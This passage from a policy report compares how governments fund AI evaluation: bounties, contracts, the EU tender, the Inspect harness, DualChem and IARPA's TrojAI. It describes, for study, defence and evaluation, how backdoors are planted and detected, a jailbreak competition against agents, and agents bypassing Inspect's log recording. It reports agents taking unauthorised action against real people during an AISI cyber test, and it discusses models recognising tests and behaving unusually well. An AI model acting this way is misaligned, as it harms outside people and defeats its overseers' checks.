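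The bounty attracted people from outside the usual group of evaluators. AISI extended the first deadline by two weeks because of high interest. Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations* advertised a London event where newcomers could learn from an AISI researcher, draft a design and compete for £3,400 in prizes separate from the bounty.

It is unclear what AISI got for its money. Its list of organisational announcements up to December 2025 includes the launch of the bounty and the winners of the Systemic Safety Grants, but no result for the bounty. AISI may be using some of the tasks and keeping them secret, which would be sensible for tests it runs on unreleased models. Few submissions may have been good enough. In a separate contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals, Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. At three hours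 each, checking that many submissions would take one reviewer almost six months.

Prizes work better when success is easy to verify. AISI was the main sponsor of a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. Beaumont reports that the competition found 62,000 vulnerabilities. A successful attack leaves a record that a judge can check, and Gray Swan says AISI's staff helped calibrate the automated judging and reviewed every appeal by hand. Judging a new test is harder, because a task can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The competition was less independent of developers than AISI's own bounty, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored it.

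### A contract without competition

AISI concentrates on the most serious risks from advanced models. The British government created a separate fund for the wider market in AI assurance, meaning services that check and communicate whether an AI system meets stated requirements. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed AISI, announced the £11 million fund in September 2025. It was to support research, pilot projects and prototypes, especially for highly capable systems.

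Much of the fund's purpose now falls to one laboratory, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is Britain's national measurement institute. In January 2026 DSIT gave NPL a contract to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. The centre is to speed up the creation of testing tools, research good practice, help companies develop assurance products and share knowledge across the sector.

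NPL calls the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund. If the contract is paid for from the £11 million, it will use about 95% of that money before tax, leaving little for the start-ups and pilot projects that the fund seemed, from its description, meant to support. They could still benefit through the centre, but NPL would then decide which of them to work with.

No other organisation could bid. DSIT cited an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and a lack of reasonable alternatives. NPL has a strong claim to the measurement work, because a national measurement institute has experience in what AI testing lacks, such as calibrating instruments and stating how uncertain a result is. Its claim to the centre's other tasks is weaker, because universities and private firms also build AI tests, run research programmes and hold industry events. DSIT could have opened those parts to competition.

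The approach was fast. DSIT published its intention and its award decision about half an hour apart on the morning of 7 January. The parties signed on 21 January, after a pause of eight working days to give others time to object.

DSIT's performance indicators require little of NPL. It must produce at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. Another indicator counts events and outside engagements, and NPL reports once a year. At £2.6 million a year, the minimum works out at nearly £900,000 per research output. NPL will probably do much more, but DSIT could not use these numbers to tell a useful centre from a poor one. Better indicators would track how many outside evaluators use the centre's tools, or whether a second laboratory gets the same results with them.

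### An open tender

In 2025 the EU's AI Office invited bids for technical assistance with its legal duty to assess general-purpose AI models. The assistance was worth €9.08 million in total, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Bids were due by 25 August. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) notes that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

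The Commission divided the work into six contracts, or lots. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber-attacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which include damage to society and democracy

The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post, lists €2 million for the lot on cyber-attacks, €1.8 million each for those on weapons and loss of control, and €1.2 million for the one on manipulation. That leaves about €2.3 million for the other two lots together.

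For each risk, the contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of model ability should cause concern. It then builds tests to match and fits existing public tests into the same scheme. It also writes a standard procedure for reporting results, briefs the office regularly and carries out more complicated studies on request. Starting from the risk is a strength, because many benchmarks start from whatever questions are easy to write.

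The weapons lot went to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk, with three more organisations as subcontractors. The work will last three years, so the six organisations will share about €600,000 a year. The consultancy Technopolis Group will lead the sociotechnical lot until the end of 2028, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. There is less public information about who leads the other four lots.

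Open competition does not guarantee a wide choice of suppliers. SecureBio (2026) had already won an evaluation award from CAISI, so the American and European governments now both depend partly on the same small group for biological tests. This may make the tests more consistent, but a mistake in the group's methods could affect both governments. The forum post cited the tender as an example of money that AI safety organisations were missing out on. Small groups may find it easier to join a consortium than to bid alone. Three of the organisations on the weapons lot joined as subcontractors.

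The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) specifies that the new tools will be "private to the Commission". As with DualChem, secrecy protects the tests but prevents outside researchers from checking them, so they cannot tell whether €9 million was well spent.

### Shared facilities and university programmes

A government can also pay for test sites to which others bring their systems. The European Commission and member states share the cost of the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where a company can, for example, try a weeding robot in real fields without building its own test farm.

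The facilities make testing cheaper and last longer than a typical grant, but their usual customer is the company that made the product, which has little reason to publish a bad result. The facilities would do more for independent evaluation if funders reserved some time for third-party evaluators and required them to publish their results. NIST's testbed programme gives the public body more control because NIST supplies the data.

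In North America, much of the public money for research on testing goes through universities. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST set up TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. Canada's AI safety institute funds researchers through CIFAR, an independent research organisation that already had close links with the country's AI laboratories. The institute and CIFAR also joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project. Using an established funder means a new institute doesn't have to build its own peer review system, and it puts some distance between ministers and the choice of projects.

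A newer American plan would give the government a larger role. Granted AI (2026) describes AI Forge, a forum that NSF and the defence research agency DARPA would jointly govern, with CAISI as a third partner. It would support university-led projects worth $750,000 to $3 million and would "fund, guide, and manage" them through a non-profit. Participants would share their intellectual property, preferably under open-source licences. In June 2026 the agencies were still asking for comments on the plan. Unlike a £200,000 grant, the awards would be large enough to keep a team of engineers together, but researchers would have less freedom to change direction.

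### Speed and control

The programmes took very different amounts of time to choose who would do the work.

| Programme | Starting point | Selection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for AI Measurement | Notice published, 7 January 2026 | Contract signed, 21 January | 2 weeks |
| Challenge Fund | Any application | Funding decision | 8–10 weeks, as planned |
| Evaluation bounty | Call opened, 5 November 2024 | Designs chosen by 19 January 2025 | 11 weeks, as planned |
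| Alignment Project | Call opened, 30 July 2025 | Decisions due 5–19 November | 14–16 weeks, as planned |
| EU technical assistance | Bids due, 25 August 2025 | Work began, January 2026 | More than 4 months |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Call opened, 15 October 2024 | Winners announced, 3 April 2025 | 24 weeks |

The two weeks for NPL understate the time taken, because DSIT must have worked out the contract's terms before it published anything, and the centre did not start until April. The EU figure leaves out bidders' preparation time. The ranking is still probably right, because peer review of hundreds of proposals takes months, and a government that already knows whom it wants can skip that step.

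Faster selection is less open. A direct contract helps only an organisation that officials already know. The bounty was open to programmers without an employer, whereas the Systemic Safety Grants required applicants to have one. The Alignment Project compromised by offering to match independent researchers with an institution that could receive the money for them.

Control is harder to weigh, because too much government control would undermine the independence of the evaluation. A contract lets the government specify the test, own it and keep it secret, which suits a regulator that may have to defend its findings against a developer in court. A grant leaves those decisions to researchers, who may build something other than what the government wanted but can also publish results that embarrass it.

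Little evidence shows which route gives the best tools for the money. Funders have published the number of applications and awards, and sometimes the winners' names, but rarely what the winners built, whether anyone used it or how it compared with a tool from another route. AISI has the most visible results, but it also had priority access to developers' models and far more money than any of the grant schemes.

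### A cyber test for £5 million

Suppose a government has £5 million for a new test of whether AI agents can break into company networks, and it needs the first results within a year. It has a few officials who understand AI but no institute like AISI.

An ordinary grant round is too slow. If it followed the timetable of the Systemic Safety Grants, choosing the winners would take almost six months and the research another year. A new institute would not be ready in time either, since AISI's predecessor needed about ten months to go from its creation to its first pre-release tests. A bounty could supply individual tasks in time, but nobody would be responsible for making them work together.

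The best choice is a contract for the main system, supported by a small in-house team, a bounty and two grants. The money could go as follows:

- £1.5 million for six specialists for a year, at £250,000 each with all employment costs, which is close to the figure that IFP used for CAISI
- £2 million for a contractor to build several simulated networks and the secure facility that runs them
- £400,000 for a bounty, enough for 30 tasks at an average of £10,000 and £2,000 of computing for each of 50 promising designs
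- £400,000 for two research grants to check the test
- £700,000 for computing and unexpected costs

The contract should be open to competition. Many security firms build simulated networks for training, so this government could hardly argue, as DSIT could with its national measurement institute, that only one supplier can do the work. One contract with a short specification should take less time than the EU's six lots. The £2 million is about the size of the EU's whole cyber lot, which covers a wider range of services, but paying relatively more for a narrower job is reasonable when the deadline is so short.

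In the first three months, the specialists would write the specification, choose the contractor and open the bounty. If the bounty followed AISI's timetable, finished tasks would arrive in about the fifth or sixth month. The contractor would have until the eighth month to deliver working networks. The two grant holders would then spend two months looking for faults, for example by asking security experts to attempt the tasks and checking whether an agent could score well by cheating. That would leave about two months to test models.

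The contractor must spend some of its money on isolating the AI systems it tests. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in a cyber test AISI ran in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. A team that discovers such a problem in the eleventh month will miss its deadline.

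The government should own the networks and keep some tasks secret as held-out data. Grant holders should have a written right to publish their criticisms without asking permission, and no developer should help fund them. These terms are very easy to include at the start but difficult to add after an awkward result.

If the government already had a team with its own cyber ranges, as AISI does, it could drop most of the £2 million contract and spend the money on harder tasks and more thorough checks. If it had no officials able to judge the contractor's work, it should hire the six specialists before signing anything, even if that risks missing the deadline. If it had three years instead of one, it could put a larger share into grants, because researchers would have time to compare several ways of measuring the same skill.

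## Building shared software for running tests

Simulated networks are of little use to an evaluator without software that runs AI agents on them and records what the agents do. A contractor could write that software from scratch, as many evaluation teams have, or use Inspect, the test harness that AISI uses for its own work, which has been free to download since May 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), Inspect has the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice.

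### How Inspect runs a test

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's manual for the framework, explains the steps through worked examples. An evaluator starts with a dataset, usually a table with one column of inputs and one of targets. An input might ask how to store passwords securely, and the target would name suitable ways of scrambling them. In a test of an AI agent, each row can also include files for the agent to find when it starts.

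The evaluator then chooses a procedure, called a solver in Inspect. The simplest one sends each input to the model and collects the reply. For multiple-choice questions, Inspect can shuffle the options with a fixed random seed, so that a second evaluator gets the same order. An agent runs in a loop in which the model uses a tool, such as a command line, and receives the result, then either takes another step or submits an answer. In one of the manual's examples, the agent has to find a piece of text, known as a flag, hidden on a Linux machine. It gets three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. Evaluators can also cap time, spending and tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's input and output.

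An agent that can type commands could damage the computer it runs on, so Inspect runs them in an isolated environment called a sandbox. The manual's examples use Docker containers, which are separated from one another but share the host computer's operating system. For riskier tests, Inspect also works with virtual machines, which have their own operating systems and are harder to escape. The evaluator still has to decide what the sandbox can reach, and a mistake can give an agent internet access.

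The scorer then grades the agent's answer. For the hidden flag, it only has to check whether the answer contains the right text. Mathematics is slightly harder, because 2*x* + 3 and 3 + 2*x* are the same answer, so the manual shows a scorer that uses a model to check whether two expressions are equivalent. Longer replies need an automated judge, and unless the evaluator chooses another one, the model under test grades its own answers. This is a poor default for independent evaluation, and anyone who relies on scores from Inspect should find out which model did the grading.

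Inspect saves the messages, tool calls and scores in a log, which evaluators can read in a viewer. A score of zero might mean that the model lacked the skill, refused the task or had a broken tool, and the log usually shows which. A second evaluator can also rescore the saved answers without paying to run the model again. But the log is only useful if the agent can't tamper with it. The UK AI Security Institute's list of changes to Inspect includes a fix that stops agents' commands from bypassing the recording.

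The evaluator can switch models without changing any of these steps. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers and open-weight models running on the evaluator's own hardware, so comparing two models can be as simple as running the same command with a different model name.

### The library of ready-made tests

A companion library called Inspect Evals supplies tests to run in Inspect. AISI launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests in areas such as coding, cybersecurity and general knowledge. The library had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and now has over 200.

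The library exists because researchers often publish a benchmark with code that worked for their paper and then stop maintaining it. The library's maintainers adapt this code to Inspect, check it, and repair it when other software changes. For example, a new version of a widely used package from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, stopped some of the tests from working.

AISI pays other organisations to do this maintenance. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Arcadia Impact had managed the library under contract since January and delivered work worth about £110,000. It asked AISI to increase the team from 1.5 to 3 full-time posts, but AISI's next contract provided £53,000 for three months. This was enough for 1.2 posts, partly because the budget now had to cover value-added tax, and it gave the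 team about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer contributors promptly.

Donors covered the shortfall with $50,000 through Manifund, a funding website. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The shortfall was less than 0.1% of AISI's annual budget, and AISI's own staff were among the library's main users.

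The maintainer is now Generality Labs, a London non-profit, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November. Only approved contributors may now submit code. Other people can report a fault by sending in their logs, or keep a test in their own repository and add it to a public register. This saves the maintainers from reviewing every proposed change, but it leaves the people who wrote the registered tests responsible for keeping them working.

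There is good evidence that other evaluators rely on this software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, reports that Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own, has built its testing platform on Inspect. AISI also reports that other governments use the software, but doesn't name them. An AISI researcher quoted in Arcadia Impact's appeal says that one government body, CAISI, based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the copy in the library.

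Companies build on Inspect too. The UK AI Security Institute lists Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing how models behave, among Inspect's extensions, along with a Hugging Face tool for running tests on that company's hardware. There is less evidence of use at universities. The Vector Institute helped create the library, and a contributor from a student group at Harvard praised its maintainers for their quick reviews, but neither fact shows how many academics use it for research. Most of these accounts come from AISI or from a team that was raising money, but some are easy to check because METR and Anthropic have published their code.

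### A $300 test that costs over $1 million

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks for an AI agent and runs each three times, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. If each run uses 50,000 tokens, the total is:

200 × 3 × 50,000 = 30 million tokens

At $10 per million tokens, the bill is $300.

The calculation depends on whether the 50,000 tokens are the length of the final transcript or the total the model processes. An agent usually rereads the whole conversation at every step. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens, the final transcript is 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,500 + 5,000 + … + 50,000 = 525,000 tokens. The bill would then be $3,150, before any discount for text the model has already read.

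The evaluator may also need to let the agent work longer. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computing agents could use changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A limit that saves money can therefore make a model look weaker than it is.

Even so, the model is a minor expense when the test is new. The table shows estimated first-year costs, based on the pay rates from AISI's bounty and Arcadia Impact's staff budget, converted to dollars. The working times are illustrative.

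| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running one model | 30 million tokens at $10 per million | $300 |
| Writing the tasks | 200 tasks at $4,000, the bottom of AISI's range | $800,000 |
| Expert checking | Four hours per task at $133 an hour | $107,000 |
| Reading the logs | Ten minutes for each of 600 runs at $133 an hour | $13,000 |
| Security | One engineer for six months to build and test the sandbox | $80,000 |
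| Maintenance | One engineer for a year | $160,000 |

The total is about $1.16 million, and tokens make up less than 0.03% of it. Short written questions would cost far less to write, and running costs would be far higher for a test that gives agents days of computing. But for many agent tests, free credits from a developer would cover one of the smallest costs.

Greater precision is expensive for the same reason. With 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points. Running the same tasks again reduces only the part of the error that comes from luck on each attempt. Halving the rest requires about 800 tasks. The 600 extra tasks would cost $2.4 million, plus $900 for the extra tokens.

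These proportions are the best argument for sharing tests. If ten institutes each built this test and ran it on one model, they would spend a total of $11.6 million. If one institute built it and all ten used it, they would spend about $1.3 million, most of it before the first run.

### NIST's Dioptra

Other governments have paid for software with different purposes. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a NIST platform for studying attacks on machine-learning systems. A researcher can replace the dataset, model, attack or defence and leave everything else unchanged. For example, a researcher can test a defence by running the same attack with and without it and comparing the results.

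Open development of Dioptra began in 2022, and the first full release came in July 2024 under an order from President Biden, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Huang, a reporter for the technology site BTW, observed at the time that Dioptra worked only with models on the user's own machines. That excluded leading commercial models, which their developers do not let users download.

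NIST now presents version 1.1.0 of its *Dioptra* software as a platform for testing all the qualities in the agency's definition of trustworthy AI. It is meant for developers, buyers and third-party auditors. The software records the full history of an experiment so that others can repeat it. It has user accounts, but NIST still describes access controls as "coming soon". Until they are available, an auditor who tests confidential models from two rival companies would need to keep them on separate installations.

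### Singapore's AI Verify and Project Moonshot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed AI Verify before chatbots became common. Its toolkit tests conventional models, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, for fairness, robustness and explainability. Companies using the accompanying framework also answer questions about how they manage AI. IMDA released the code in 2023 and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. The foundation's founding members included Google, Microsoft and IBM.

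IMDA's *Project Moonshot* describes the agency's tool for testing applications built on large language models. The tool covers four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to defeat an application's safeguards. Automated agents write some of these hostile prompts. A company can set Moonshot to run whenever it changes its application, which would catch new faults before customers encounter them. The initial tests suit applications that answer questions, so they are a poor fit for agents that take actions.

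Moonshot's code exists in two places, which makes it easy to misjudge whether the tool is still maintained. The original version was last changed on 11 December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects. IMDA has published a separate version for general use and says it is actively developing new features there. In November 2026 the AI Verify Foundation still offered AI Verify and Moonshot, as well as a programme to accredit third-party testers.

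### Japan's evaluation tool

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had published guides to testing, but companies needed specialist knowledge to turn them into test questions. J-AISI therefore built a tool and released it in September 2025, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). J-AISI also expected the tool to help it explain Japan's approach to other governments.

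The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書* (2026) describes the tool, which tests systems that take in and produce text. It sends the system 258 questions, and an automated judge checks whether each reply follows the expected approach. People answer another 92 questions about matters that the system's replies cannot show, such as who is responsible for the system. The tool combines the results into scores under ten headings, including privacy and harmful output.

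J-AISI set no pass mark because the necessary level of safety depends on the use. It mainly expects companies to compare the same system before and after a change. Small differences could mislead them because the 258 questions are spread over ten headings, with only about 26 in each. One changed answer could alter a heading's automated result by almost four percentage points, and language models often answer the same question differently on different days.

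A task force of companies, including Fujitsu, NTT, NEC and Microsoft, met monthly from October 2025 to March 2026 to suggest improvements. Its members called for tests of AI agents and for several automated judges instead of one. They did no development work during those months and left the detailed requirements for the following year. These companies know what businesses will find practical, but some of them also develop AI models, so J-AISI should not leave them to decide which weaknesses the tool looks for.

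In July 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) extended the guide underlying the tool, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024), to cover AI agents. The tool as released can evaluate an agent's written output but cannot monitor its actions.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What it tests | Licence | Who paid | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Leading models and agents | MIT | UK government, through AISI | Frequent releases in 2026 |
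| Dioptra | Attacks, defences and other aspects of trustworthiness | CC BY 4.0 | US government, through NIST | Version 1.1.0, with work continuing |
| AI Verify | Conventional models and companies' processes | Apache 2.0 | Singapore government, through IMDA | Still offered in November 2026 |
| Project Moonshot | Applications built on language models | Apache 2.0 | Singapore government, through IMDA | Development continues in a newer version |
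| J-AISI's tool | Text systems and companies' processes | Apache 2.0 | Japanese government, through J-AISI | Improvements planned from April 2026 |

All these licences allow commercial use. Apache 2.0 also gives users rights to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, which companies' lawyers tend to like. Dioptra's licence is an odd choice because Creative Commons designed it for works such as texts and images, excluded patents from it and advises against using it for software.

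Inspect is the most suitable of the five for testing a developer's claims about a new model, because it can run agents on difficult tasks and works with most providers. AI Verify, Moonshot and the Japanese tool mainly help companies check their own products, so they add little independent evidence. The EU's testing facilities also add little.

### Open code or restricted code

Open code lets anyone repeat a test, look for mistakes and adapt the test to another language, but it does not come with the models or computing power needed to run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *About* page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. A university that downloads Inspect gets neither that computing access nor the institute's early access to models.

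Even a government institute can be in this position, as Kenya's seems to have been in the July 2025 agent tests. In a statement of research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for secure access for independent third parties.

AISI has also tried to share some of its practical knowledge. Its Engineering Playbook explains how to isolate dangerous tests, record and limit researchers' calls to model providers, give researchers data and computing power, and run very large open-weight models on supercomputers. It links to the code AISI has released for these systems. The playbook could save a new institute months of design work, though the institute would still need engineers to build and operate the systems.

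The best reason to restrict code is that developers could train their models on the tests, but this applies mostly to the tasks and answers. Inspect loads a dataset separately from the code that runs it, so an evaluator can publish the code and keep the questions secret. In its testbed programme, NIST similarly publishes the task specifications but keeps the evaluation data out of model training.

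If a harness is open, a developer can study its standard prompt wording and sandbox layout, and a model trained on such material might recognise a test and behave unusually well. Evaluators can change those details for important tests without hiding the whole program. Public funders should normally require the harness code to be open but allow tasks to stay secret when publishing them would make them less useful.

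### One framework or several

A common framework saves money and makes results easier to compare. If AISI and CAISI both run a hacking test from the same library, a difference in scores is less likely to come from the way each team wrote its code. Engineers can also move between organisations without learning a new system.

The drawback of shared software is that a fault in it affects everyone who uses it. For example, the flaw that let an agent bypass Inspect's recording was in software that AISI, METR and Apollo Research all use. Two separately written harnesses would be unlikely to share such a fault, so if their results differed, evaluators would know to look for one. Running a second harness on every test would be wasteful, but it is worth the money when a government is about to act on the result.

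Some of the variety among public tools is justified. Inspect is a poor replacement for Dioptra for testing whether altered images can fool a camera system, and neither includes AI Verify's questions about how a company is run. The overlap between Moonshot and Japan's tool is harder to justify. Both test text applications with sets of questions, and both governments also offer checklists for companies. Moonshot's licence would have let J-AISI add Japanese questions and its own ten headings. Japan would have given up some control over the design but could have spent more on the questions, which are the expensive part.

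### Depending on one government team

The team that uses a harness every day is usually the best one to maintain it, because it notices faults quickly and knows which features matter. Inspect has benefited from this. Its version number rose from 0.3.224 on 20 May 2026 to at least 0.3.285 six months later, which is about ten releases a month. Users need updates this often because model providers keep changing how their systems connect to other software.

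In-house maintenance also exposes users abroad to British decisions in which they have no say. If ministers cut AISI's engineering team, evaluators in Washington or Tokyo could still legally use Inspect, but they would soon have trouble connecting it to new models, and nobody would be responsible for fixing security faults. AISI could cause the same problems by moving its engineers to a more urgent project.

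The MIT licence would let another organisation copy the code and continue developing it. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect, but that number is a poor guide to how many could run the project, since some people contribute one small fix and never return. The most likely successor is Meridian Labs, which already develops Inspect with AISI. Its founder, JJ Allaire, created the framework while working at the institute. An AI developer could also take over. The code would remain open, but a company whose models governments test would then decide which changes to accept.

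The test library's staff shortage in 2025 shows that outside maintenance has its own risks. It can also create conflicts of interest. Arcadia Impact disclosed that one of its engineers was also working for Anthropic at the time. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a funder can reasonably require someone other than the engineer to approve scoring changes to tests that will be used on the other employer's models.

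A better arrangement would combine the two. AISI would keep engineers who know the code, pay an outside maintainer on a multi-year contract, and authorise at least one other organisation to publish new versions. At Arcadia Impact's rates, three full-time engineers cost about £360,000 a year, roughly 0.5% of AISI's budget. CAISI and other governments that use the software could share the bill, which would give them some influence over what gets repaired first.

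## Building tests for safety, security and trustworthiness

A harness such as Inspect runs whatever tasks an evaluator loads into it, whether or not they are good tests. The funder's harder job is to turn a concern into useful tests. For example, the concern that AI will help people make chemical weapons is too vague to test. A more useful version is that someone with a chemistry degree could use an AI model to plan a dangerous procedure that they couldn't plan alone. This version specifies the person, the kind of help and the result.

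Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent, so they need a safe way to estimate whether a model would help someone do it. The cheapest way is to score the model on written questions. Comparing people's scores with and without the model gives better evidence, because it directly measures how much the model helps them. Evaluators can also watch people attempt a harmless procedure that requires the same skills, but this takes a laboratory and several months.

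### DualChem and dangerous chemistry

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, measures both what models know and how much they help people. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose the subject. Sehwag (2026) writes in *Introducing DualChem* that CAISI and other government specialists then advised on the scope and question categories.

Chemists, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions. They chose questions that either an honest researcher or a criminal might ask, such as how to synthesise a protein, and avoided openly malicious requests. This makes the test more realistic, because a careful criminal wouldn't mention a weapon. It also makes the model's behaviour harder to score, since even experts may disagree about whether the model should help.

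The questions also have to be difficult enough. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks are no longer informative about new models. Recent gains came mostly on hard tasks that, in theory, matter most for real-world risk. A funder that pays a flat rate per question will tend to get too many easy ones.

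Scale reported accuracy, refusals and danger ratings separately. A single score would have hidden the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because a model that refused every question would be very safe but useless to chemists.

AI assistance raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32% to about 48%. This is direct evidence of uplift, but only for written work. The assisted participants did about as well as the average model alone, so they may mostly have repeated the AI's answers.

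Sehwag doesn't say whether the unassisted participants could search the internet. If they couldn't, some of the gain may have come from having any reference source at all. Two biology studies avoided this problem by giving the comparison group internet access.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks that can be done at a computer. The novices with AI did better, and on some tasks they also did better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory between June and August 2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and chance could easily explain the difference.

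The two findings are compatible, because people can know the steps of a procedure and still fail to carry them out. For a funder, the written test is a cheap early warning, and the laboratory trial is stronger evidence about real danger. But the trial is slow, and models have improved so much since mid-2025 that its result is a poor guide to how much they could help a novice now.

### Who paid for DualChem

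Neither Scale's announcement nor FedScoop's report gives the cost of DualChem or says who paid for it. Scale and the government signed a type of research and development agreement under which a US agency can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot give the company money. So unless Scale also had a separate contract, it probably covered its own costs, and the public contribution was government experts' time.

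The government got DualChem cheaply, but most of the work was done by Scale, a company with interests in the results. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Scale also told FedScoop that it could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about, so DualChem is partly an advertisement. None of this shows that the scores are wrong. A funder that wanted stronger evidence could pay a university laboratory to write a smaller set of questions and check whether they ranked the models in roughly the same order.

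DualChem is the partnership's first benchmark and one of the most recent publicly announced government-backed tests of dangerous capability. Its scores are a reasonable guide to 2026 models, but they will become outdated quickly as models improve.

### TrojAI and hidden backdoors

A backdoor, or Trojan, is a harmful behaviour hidden in a model. The model works normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then it fails in the way the attacker wants. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* gives the example of a yellow sticky note that makes a vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. An ordinary benchmark would miss this because its photographs of stop signs don't include sticky notes.

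In 2019, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme to detect backdoors in AI models. IARPA's *TrojAI* explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because their users often cannot inspect the training data. NIST and three other testing organisations created collections of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams then wrote programs, called detectors, that examine a model and estimate how likely it is to contain a backdoor. The teams were in the same position as a company that acquires a model without knowing its full history (Resilience Media, 2026).

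The testers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the right answer for every model. Few AI tests have such reliable answers to score against. The method's weakness is that a real attacker may use a trigger unlike any the testers thought of.

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 20 dated sets of models for testing trojan detection, from June 2020 to April 2024. The first sets contained image classifiers. Later ones contained systems that process text, play simple games, or spot malicious files and network traffic, and the April 2024 set contained large language models. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the final research teams.

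In the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main ways to find a backdoor:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's numerical weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when there are similar models to compare.
- Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing but was arguably the most successful method, particularly as the models grew.

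Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. The teams also found "natural" Trojans, which nobody had planted. For instance, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. A detector that finds such a weakness may be useful even if it can't show that anyone tampered with the model.

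Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, was fairly reliable at removing some triggers. The final report, however, concludes that defenders can't be certain a treated model is free of backdoors.

The biggest gap in backdoor detection is in large language models. They have an enormous number of possible inputs, and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a particular word. Reese and colleagues judge that traditional detection methods are inadequate for this. That matters for IFP's budget because even the smallest version of CAISI that IFP priced would check foreign models for backdoors. More staff would help CAISI search for them, but no one can yet promise reliable results.

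TrojAI has ended, and its published models remain its most useful product for other evaluators. Reese counts more than 150 publications from the programme's teams and says that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which did not take part, used the data to develop their own defence. He would like an independent laboratory to check AI models before the government buys them, as product-safety laboratories check electrical goods, but the programme did not create one.

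### Deceptive inputs and cyber-attacks

An attacker can also deceive a model that nobody has tampered with. For example, a specially designed pattern printed on a wall may cause a camera system to detect an object that isn't there. The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on this problem through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme, announced in 2019.

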